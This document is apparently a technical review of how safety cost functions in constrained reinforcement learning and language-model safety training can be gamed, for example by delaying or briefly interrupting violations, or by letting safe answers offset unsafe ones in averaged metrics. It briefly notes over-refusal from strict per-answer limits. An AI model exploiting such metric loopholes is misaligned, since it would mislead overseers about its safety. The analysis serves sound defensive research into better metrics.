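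Ending an episode early can also distort a cost. In some methods, a violation creates a probability δ that the episode ends, and training multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) warns that this factor also shrinks any penalties in the reward. If a step has a task reward of 2 and a penalty of 6, its total is −4. With δ = 0.75 the total becomes −1, and with δ = 1 it becomes zero, however large the penalty was. A more serious violation can therefore improve the agent's score. The study avoids this by keeping every part of the reward at or above zero, for example by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalizing jerky movement, so that a violation can only reduce the total.

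Designers who have to keep a benchmark's cost function can still record the excess over the limit at every step and use it to calculate the peak, duration and total violation. Some software, such as *SINERGYM*, makes this easier by reporting the separate values that go into its reward, so a researcher can see whether a lower discomfort penalty came from fewer cold hours or less severe cold.

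## Charging a learned agent for its worst moment or its longest violation

The safety costs in the previous section depend only on the current step, so their sum can't equal the peak violation. A violation of 3 units would need a safety cost of 3 to match the peak of the record (3, 0), but 1.5 to match the peak of (3, 3). The sum also can't equal the length of the longest unbroken run of violations, because shuffling the steps can change that length but not the sum.

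A cost that charges for a peak or a run depends on the past, so the agent's state has to include the relevant part of the past. Otherwise the agent can't predict the cost of its next action. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives an example with a ten-step episode and a budget of five costly steps. The best policy spends five steps in the costly state and then leaves. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell the second costly step from the fifth, so it has to guess when to leave. Adding the cost so far to the state solves this, but raises the number of possible states from 2 to 20.

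For peaks, this memory can change which action is safer. Suppose the largest violation so far is 6. Action A leads to a violation of 12 or 0, and action B to 9 or 7, each with equal probability. A has the lower average violation at the next step, 6 against 8, but the episode's peak can no longer fall below 6, so it will average 9 after A and 8 after B. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) uses these numbers for an agent that seeks the largest possible reward.

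### Charging only for a new peak

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the largest cost so far, M, to the agent's state. At each step, the agent incurs only the amount by which the new violation v exceeds it:

charge = max(v − M, 0)

For violations of 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, this gives:

| Step | Violation | Largest so far | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
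| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The charges add up to 4, the peak. Because they form an ordinary sum, existing training methods need only modest changes to use them.

The same construction works with an indicator cost. The first violation adds 1 to the total and later ones add nothing, so the expected total is the probability of at least one violation in an episode. The agent in the previous section that was unsafe for ten steps in 1% of its episodes has an expected cost of 0.01 with the running maximum, instead of 0.1.

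The drawback is that repeat violations below the old peak add no penalty. The same is true within a single plan under a peak penalty, but an MPC controller can discard an old peak when it replans, while M lasts until the episode ends. If a gust pushes a drone 3 units past its limit at step 10 of a 1,000-step episode, violations of up to 3 units add no penalty for the remaining 990 steps.

The charge also favours breaking the limit early. Suppose each unit of violation adds 2 to the reward per step, and each unit of new peak subtracts 100. Raising the peak is worthwhile only if the agent can use the extra room for more than 50 steps, so the best policy may break the limit at the start of a long episode but never in a short one.

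A small linear penalty on every violation reduces both problems. At 0.1 per unit, the total penalty for the five violations in the table rises from 4 to 5.3, and staying 3 units over the limit for 990 steps adds 297.

### Results on simulated robots

Zhao and colleagues tested the running maximum on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. The cost of a hazard was the robot's depth inside it, and touching a pillar cost 1 per step. They compared their method with an unconstrained algorithm and seven safe-learning methods, all with a budget of zero. The table shows the average total cost per episode at the end of training for some of these methods:

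| Task | Unconstrained | Adjusted multiplier | CPO | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Two-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The running maximum had the lowest total cost in 12 of the 14 tasks with reported figures. In the other two, both with drones, a method that corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out did better. The running maximum's reward was at most 3% below that of the unconstrained algorithm, except in the task with eight pillars, where it was 7% lower.

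These results show that the running maximum can be a good training signal, but they provide little evidence of how it shapes violations. With a budget of zero, only a policy with no violations is acceptable, whether the cost measures the peak or the total. A test with a permitted peak above zero would show whether the robots use the unpenalized violations below it. The figures also come from only two runs per method.

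In another task with a humanoid robot, the running maximum led to the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost per episode than several other methods. The robot took longer routes around the hazards, so its episodes had more steps.

When an agent is charged only for new peaks, every charge after the highest peak is zero, so most of the examples from which it learns to predict future cost are zeros. Zhao and colleagues discarded enough of these zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and non-zero examples. In a drone task, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero, while training on all the examples gave a lower reward and a higher cost.

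The method limits the expected peak, which can hide rare, deep violations. An agent whose peak is always 0.1 has the same expected peak as one whose peak is 10 in 1% of episodes. A successor, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limits the expected peak plus k times its variance. With k = 1, the first agent scores 0.1 and the second 1.09. (Variance is in squared units, so a suitable k depends on the units of the cost.)

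### Counting an unbroken run

To penalize long violations, the designer can add a counter to the agent's state that rises by 1 on each step over the limit and resets to zero on the first step within it. If the penalty on each violating step equals the counter's value, a run of four violating steps has a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and a run of ten has a total of 55, while four separate one-step violations total only 4.

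This penalizes each extra step of a run more than the one before, but the total isn't the length of the longest run. To penalize only that length, the designer can apply the running maximum to the counter. For a run of two steps followed later by a run of three, the counter alone gives a total penalty of 3 + 6 = 9. With the running maximum, the penalties are 1 and 1 in the first run and 0, 0 and 1 in the second, which add up to 3. As with peaks, the drawback is that any run no longer than the longest so far adds no penalty.

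Because the counter resets, the agent can also lower its cost by briefly interrupting a violation. If it returns within the limit for one step halfway through ten violating steps, the cost falls from 55 to 30. That is reasonable if the equipment can recover in one step, as it might after a voltage sag. If recovery takes longer, the agent has cut its cost by almost half while doing nearly the same harm.

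A counter that decays slowly removes most of this incentive. Suppose it still rises by 1 on each violating step but loses only 10% of its value on each step within the limit:

| Four violating steps | Resetting counter | Decaying counter |
|---|---|---|
| In one run | 10 | 10 |
| Two runs of two, one step apart | 6 | 9.6 |
| Separate, one step apart | 4 | 9.0 |
| Separate, 30 steps apart | 4 | 4.1 |

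The counter should decay as fast as the harm wears off. If half the harm wears off in 20 steps, the counter should keep about 96.6% of its value on each step within the limit.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of current and future rewards at each violation, as if the episode might end there. If every violating step multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.9, four such steps reduce it to 66% of its original value. The reduction is the same whether the four steps are consecutive or far apart, so the method penalizes the total time in violation, not the length of each violation.

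Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles to walk. One version of their method produced a gait as realistic as the best from an earlier method, and it reached its own best after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the earlier method. This shows that the approach can work on a difficult task, but gait realism doesn't measure how long violations last.

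### How discounting favours delay

If training discounts later penalties, the penalties for new peaks no longer add up to the highest peak. With the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, a violation of 4 units adds a penalty of 4 at the start of an episode, 1.46 after 100 steps and 0.20 after 300.

An agent can therefore lower its penalty by postponing an unavoidable violation, even if waiting makes the violation larger. A violation of 4 units incurs a smaller penalty than an immediate one of 3 if the agent delays it by at least 29 steps.

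Discounting distorts the counter in the same way. Four separate violations at the start of an episode, with one step between them, receive a total penalty of 3.9. An unbroken run of four that begins 100 steps later receives 3.6, although the counter is meant to penalize unbroken runs far more heavily.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by discounting the reward but not the charges, which they add up over episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The theory of discounted training doesn't cover an undiscounted sum, so they proved new bounds on how much the peak can rise when the policy changes.

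Another option is to discount the peak itself, so that the agent's objective is the largest discounted value. Veviurko and colleagues do this for rewards by dividing the stored maximum by the discount factor at each step. This keeps the stored maximum consistent with the objective, but it would be dangerous if applied to violations. After 100 steps, a stored peak of 3 would have grown to 8.2, and any violation up to that size would add no penalty.

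Discounting can help if the agent earns a reward for returning to safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that counts only the first safe arrival in a chosen set of states and discounts it by the time taken. With a factor of 0.99, arriving after 10 steps has a value of 0.90 and arriving after 100 steps has a value of 0.37, which gives the agent an incentive to arrive early.

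### Learning the worst future margin

The running maximum records the past. Reachability methods instead predict the worst violation still to come. Let g(s) be the excess over the limit in state s, which is negative when there is room to spare. If s′ is the next state, the worst future excess V satisfies:

V(s) = max(g(s), V(s′))

Suppose the next four excesses are −3, −1, 2 and −2. Working backwards from the last state, the corresponding values of V are 2, 2, 2 and −2. The first state is still 3 units inside the limit, but its value already shows that a violation of 2 is coming. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that hasn't hit an obstacle yet but is approaching it too fast for any action to prevent the crash.

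This equation is hard to learn by repeated updates because a wrong guess can persist. Suppose a robot can rest forever in a state with g = −1, and training starts with a guess of V = 5. The update gives max(−1, 5) = 5 every time, so the guess never improves.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ:

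V(s) = (1 − γ) × g(s) + γ × max(g(s), V(s′))

With γ = 0.99, the guess of 5 falls to 4.94 after one update and eventually reaches −1. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Standard numerical methods are impractical for all but small problems.

The discount also makes distant violations look smaller. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, so a violation far in the future may never happen. Suppose a robot will stay 1 unit inside its limit for n steps and then exceed it by 2. The current state's value is 3γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative if the violation is 110 or more steps away, so the state looks safe even if the violation is certain. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 1,100 steps.

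A designer can therefore raise γ until this distance exceeds the time the robot needs to avoid trouble, though wrong guesses then take longer to correct. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update that can still be learned but leaves the boundary between safe and unsafe states unchanged. In its numerical experiments, the boundary matched that of the standard undiscounted method.

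Randomness causes another error. If the current violation is 6 and the next is 12 or 0 with equal probability, the expected peak is 9. An update that averages the next value first gives max(6, 6) = 6. Veviurko and colleagues show that this shortcut can only underestimate the expected maximum, so with a safety cost it understates the danger. They fix this by including the maximum so far in the state.

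### Combining the worst case with a task

Fisac and colleagues' method finds the safest policy, but a robot that optimizes only for safety may never do its job. Yu and colleagues therefore maximize the reward in states from which the agent can stay within its limits, and minimize the worst future violation in all other states.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out that the second part can leave an agent in violation indefinitely, because violations smaller than the worst one add no penalty. The training signal is also weak, because removing one of these smaller violations doesn't change the value of any state before the worst one.

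Their method instead minimizes the discounted sum of violations when the agent can't avoid them all. They prove that, in a deterministic environment with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy then returns to safety whenever possible. For random environments, the agent also learns the probability that a violation will occur. Averaging causes no error here, because once a violation has occurred, the probability is 1 whatever happens next.

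A limit on the peak can also make the usual method of adjusting a multiplier fail, according to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, an agent can leave or stay. Leaving earns 4 and ends the episode. Staying earns 8, violates the limit by 0.5 and returns the agent to the same choice. The reward has a discount factor of 0.9, and the expected peak must not exceed 0.4.

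| Policy | Reward | Expected peak |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 80 | 0.5 |
| Leave at once | 4 | 0 |
| Leave with probability 20% at every step | 25.7 | 0.4 |
| Leave with probability 20% at the first step, otherwise always stay | 64.8 | 0.4 |

If the agent has no memory, the third policy is the best one that meets the limit, but no multiplier gives it the highest score. Always staying scores best when the multiplier is below 152, and leaving at once scores best when it is above 152.

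The fourth policy requires the agent to remember whether it has already violated the limit, so it isn't in their example. It earns much more for the same expected peak, because staying in violation after the first step doesn't raise the peak. But in 80% of episodes it remains in violation forever, while the third policy violates the limit for four steps on average. Memory therefore improves the result by the chosen measure but makes it much worse if duration also matters.

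Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the multiplier with a rule that trains the agent to lower the predicted peak when it is too high and to raise the reward otherwise. They tested it under randomly varied gravity on a cart that balances a pole and on a running robot with a limit on joint torque. Agents trained with this rule under varying gravity kept the peak within the limit in both tasks.

The test on the running robot doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the agents trained with other methods had never encountered varying gravity. During training, Yu and colleagues' method, which does use a multiplier, also kept the robot's peak within the limit.

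## Violations averaged over many episodes or prompts

Like an expected peak, any safety cost averaged over separate cases, such as an agent's episodes or the prompts people give a language model, can hide a few severe failures or many mild ones.

### One hundred prompts

Suppose language model A answers 100 prompts, and each answer has a safety cost that is negative if the answer is safe and positive if it is unsafe. Ninety answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of +9. The mean cost is 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 although a tenth of its answers are unsafe. The mean is also 0 for model B, which has 50 answers at −1 and 50 at +1, and for model C, which has 99 at −1 and one at +99.

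| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of unsafe answers | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Mean of the positive parts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Mean of the squared positive parts | 8.1 | 0.5 | 98 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 9 | 1 | 9 |

An evaluator computes the mean of the positive parts by replacing each negative cost with zero and then averaging. All three models now exceed a limit of 0.

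In a signed average, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If model A's 90 safe answers improved from −1 to −2, its ten unsafe answers could worsen from 9 to 18 without changing the mean. But extra safety in other people's answers doesn't help someone who receives dangerous instructions.

A tail average can have the same problem. Model C's worst tenth contains one answer at 99 and nine safe ones, which bring the mean down to 9, the same as model A's. Clipping before averaging raises model C's mean to 9.9.

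### Which failures remain

The choice of measure also affects what training improves. Suppose further training can lower model A's costs by a total of 45 points. It could lower the cost of each of the 90 safe answers by half a point, bring five of the ten unsafe answers down to zero, or halve the cost of all ten.

| Measure | Safe answers safer | Five unsafe answers fixed | All ten halved |
|---|---|---|---|
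| Mean | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Share of unsafe answers | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean of the positive parts | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the squared positive parts | 8.1 | 4.05 | 2.03 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean of the worst twentieth | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

The signed mean is the same for all three, so training will probably make whichever change is easiest. Clipping rules out the first option but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Squaring favours halving all ten, as it does for violations within one plan. The mean of the worst twentieth also favours halving all ten, while the share of unsafe answers favours fixing five and leaving the other five at 9. A limit of 0 on every answer rules out all three, and a limit of 4.5 allows only halving all ten.

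### The average-cost limit in Safe RLHF

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training then makes the chatbot's answers score higher on the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a second model that scores how harmful each answer is.

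They first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer, with no cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the mean cost instead, with an adjustable margin d:

mean cost + d ≤ 0

The margin makes the limit stricter but doesn't determine which answers have to improve. With d = 0.9, model A could meet the limit either by bringing its ten unsafe answers down to zero or by moving its 90 safe answers from −1 to −2.

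The second change may achieve very little, because a lower cost can just mean that the cost model assigns a higher probability to an answer being harmless. The model learns partly from labels that mark answers as harmful or harmless. A cost of zero corresponds to a 50% chance of a "harmful" label, a cost of −1 to 27%, and a cost of −2 to 12%.

Even so, three rounds of training Alpaca-7B with this method reduced the share of answers that human reviewers labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. From the second round onwards, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. This probably helped, because a mean over difficult prompts includes fewer safe answers to offset the harmful ones.

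### Penalizing only the unsafe part

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, sets negative costs to zero before averaging. It trains the model to make all answers more helpful and unsafe answers less harmful. The weight on harm rises, up to a cap, as long as any answers are unsafe, and it never falls.

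One experiment started with a model whose mean cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the mean made it no safer, because the model already met the limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
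|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's mean cost was far below zero, but almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO's mean was much lower, so some of its advantage with Llama may come from a stronger penalty rather than from clipping. The Alpaca results are a better test of clipping because the two means are close. There, 9.4% of answers were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. By the reward model's scores, both models also became slightly more helpful with RePO and less helpful with Safe RLHF.

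The cost model's percentages may be too favourable, because both methods used this kind of model in training. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe on a different set of prompts, but RePO was also ahead in its ratings.

### A limit for every prompt

Clipping still leaves one penalty weight for all prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training prompt its own limit and multiplier, so training pushes harder on the prompts that need it to stay within their limits. With a single multiplier, training pushes just as hard on prompts that are already well within the limit.

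They tested this on three tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to refuse unsafe prompts without refusing safe ones, a smaller language model had to decide when to call a software tool, and a third model had to rank search results. The table shows the mean constraint value in the worst 5% of test cases, where lower is better:

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on every case |
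|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe prompts | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Calling tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

On the ranking task, neither tightening the limit on the average nor raising the fixed penalty did much to reduce the largest violations, although the higher penalty reduced moderate ones.

With a limit on every prompt, the Llama model refused all the unsafe prompts in a held-out test set, and its score on a helpfulness benchmark fell by 5%. Refusing as many with a limit on the average over prompts lowered the score by 9%. But both limits apply to the probability of refusing, so they are no stricter for a very dangerous request than for a mildly harmful one.

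A strict limit on every prompt can be a problem if one prompt has the wrong label or conflicts with the rest of the task, so Hounie and colleagues also tried giving each prompt a slack with a squared penalty. On another test set, a cost model rated 96% of answers harmless under the strict limits, 77% with slacks, and 60% with slacks and half the penalty weight. But the models trained with slacks stayed closer to the original helpful model.

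### Training on the worst answers

Another approach is to train on a tail average, often called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J on a measure of bad outcomes instead of the mean, and reported better results than ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers trained one version on the worst tenth of answers and another on the worst nine-tenths, which is close to the average. On a harm-avoidance task, where higher scores are safer, the first version scored 8.48 on its worst fifth of answers and the second scored 5.57. The first also scored slightly higher on the worst four-fifths, at 9.14 to 8.74.

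When the task was to write positive film reviews, training on the worst tenth raised the score for the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst four-fifths from 0.89 to 0.79. Scores on this task varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.79 could be due to chance.

The tail average covers the worst answers to each prompt, and taking the mean of these averages over prompts lets good prompts offset bad ones. Suppose 10 prompts out of 100 always produce a cost of 9 and the rest always produce −1. The worst tenth of answers averages 9 for each bad prompt and −1 for each of the others, so the mean over prompts is 0. If every prompt instead produces a cost of 9 one time in ten, the mean is 9, even though 10% of answers are unsafe in both cases.

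Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare all of a model's costs with those it had before safety training. They sort both sets from lowest to highest and add up the gaps wherever the new cost is lower. The designer can give more weight to gaps at the high end. They trained Qwen2.5-3B in several ways and measured the share of safe answers:

| Training | Safe answers |
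|---|---|
| Limit on the mean (Safe RLHF) | 93% |
| Equal weight on all gaps | 92% |
| Weight only on the tail | 97% |
| Weight around one point in the ranking | 88% |

Equal weights again allow offsetting because the sum counts improvements and ignores changes for the worse. The target for the sum was 10. Model A could lower the cost of each of its 90 safe answers by 12 points and reach a sum of 10.8 without improving any unsafe answer.

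The model trained with all the weight on the tail had a higher mean cost and less helpful answers than the Safe RLHF model, but fewer of its answers were unsafe. An evaluator who looked only at mean cost would therefore have chosen the Safe RLHF model. The tail-weighted model's safety advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another language model judged its answer less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

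Results also varied widely between runs when the weight was placed around one point in the ranking, called a quantile. A quantile doesn't show how high the costs above it are, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that quantiles often understate tail risk for this reason. Model C's 95% quantile is −1, meaning that 95% of its answers have a cost of −1 or less, but its worst answer has a cost of 99.

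### Penalizing each episode over its limit

Costs for robots and other control agents are usually zero or positive, but a safe episode can still leave part of the budget for another episode to use. If the average cost per episode must not exceed 2, nine episodes with a cost of 1 leave room for one with a cost of 11.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, penalize every episode that exceeds the limit. Like Mhamed and Gu, they add the cost so far to the agent's state. They describe three penalties, each with a weight λ:

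| Penalty on an episode over the limit | Cost of 2.1 | Cost of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole cost | 2.1λ | 11λ |
| Only the excess | 0.1λ | 9λ |
| A fixed amount | The same | The same |

They prove that the second penalty is equivalent to limiting the mean excess, and the third to limiting the probability of exceeding the budget. The first penalty jumps from zero to about 2λ as soon as an episode exceeds the budget, so it combines a fixed penalty with a linear one. As λ grows without bound, the first penalty rules out every episode that exceeds the budget.

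They tested the first penalty on a simulated grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses pits. Each pit has a cost between 1 and 1.5, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 2. Their two agents met this limit after 1,000 episodes. They also tested two existing methods designed for expected-cost limits. One earned more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost, and the other learned more slowly and never met the limit.

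Penalizing individual episodes can therefore help an agent meet a limit on the average. But the grid results give only the average cost, so we can't tell whether the agents also had fewer episodes over the limit. Jiang and colleagues add that designers may need to tune the penalty for each environment.

They also use the name CVaR for the mean excess over a limit, while *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses it for the mean cost of the worst episodes. Model A's answers have a mean excess of 0.9 over a limit of 0, and the worst tenth of them average 9. The model would therefore meet a CVaR limit of 1 under the first definition but not under the second.

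### The case for averages

Limits on the mean are still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them the standard form of constrained RLHF, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also uses one.

One reason to limit the mean is that it takes less data to estimate than an average over only the worst cases, because every case contributes to it. With 100 answers, only ten contribute to the mean of the worst tenth, and only one to the mean of the worst hundredth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on a model's mean cost, and rejects the model if the bound is above the limit. For model A, the 95% bound is about 0.5, so it would be rejected at a limit of 0.

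However, even a precise bound on the mean can miss unsafe answers. If model A's safe answers scored −2 instead of −1, its mean would be −0.9 and the bound about −0.35, so the model would pass with its ten unsafe answers unchanged.

Training on the mean also tends to be steadier. A tail average uses only the worst answers in each batch and scales up their effect, tenfold for the worst tenth, so a few unusual answers can dominate an update. Limits that every answer must meet also have weaker theoretical support. Peng and colleagues point out that the usual multiplier method relies on a property that is very likely to fail under such limits.

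Averages are also less sensitive to mistakes in the cost model. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the cost model agreed with human safety labels on about 86% of answers. With a limit on every answer, training may penalize many harmless answers that the cost model misjudges, which could teach the model to refuse too often. Averaging cancels some random errors, but not a consistent tendency to miss one kind of harm.

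A clipped mean is still fairly simple, and it stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, so it is a sensible default for training. Tail averages or separate limits are suited to cases where rare failures are especially harmful. The signed mean may still be useful as a training signal, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### What to publish beside the mean

An evaluator should first publish the share of cases that exceed the limit and the number of cases tested. If 100 prompts produce no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure, assuming the test prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive.

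The distribution of costs shows how severe the failures are. Hounie and colleagues plot the share of cases with a cost below each value, so a reader can apply a different limit from the one used in training. Publishing the cost of every case is even better, because it lets other researchers calculate any of the measures above.

The evaluator should also clip costs at zero and report the mean of the worst cases for more than one share of cases, such as the worst tenth and the worst hundredth. Models A and C look similar over the worst tenth, with clipped means of 9 and 9.9, but over the worst hundredth their means are 9 and 99.

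For a language model, it helps to sample several answers to each prompt and report how many prompts fail every time. An attacker can rely on a prompt that always produces a dangerous answer, but needs repeated attempts with one that fails one time in ten. The report should also name the judge and say whether it helped train the model, since different judges can give very different failure rates.

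If the agent acts over time, the evaluator should also report the number of steps over the limit in each episode and the longest unbroken run of such steps, because neither the share of episodes over the limit nor the worst violation shows how long violations last.
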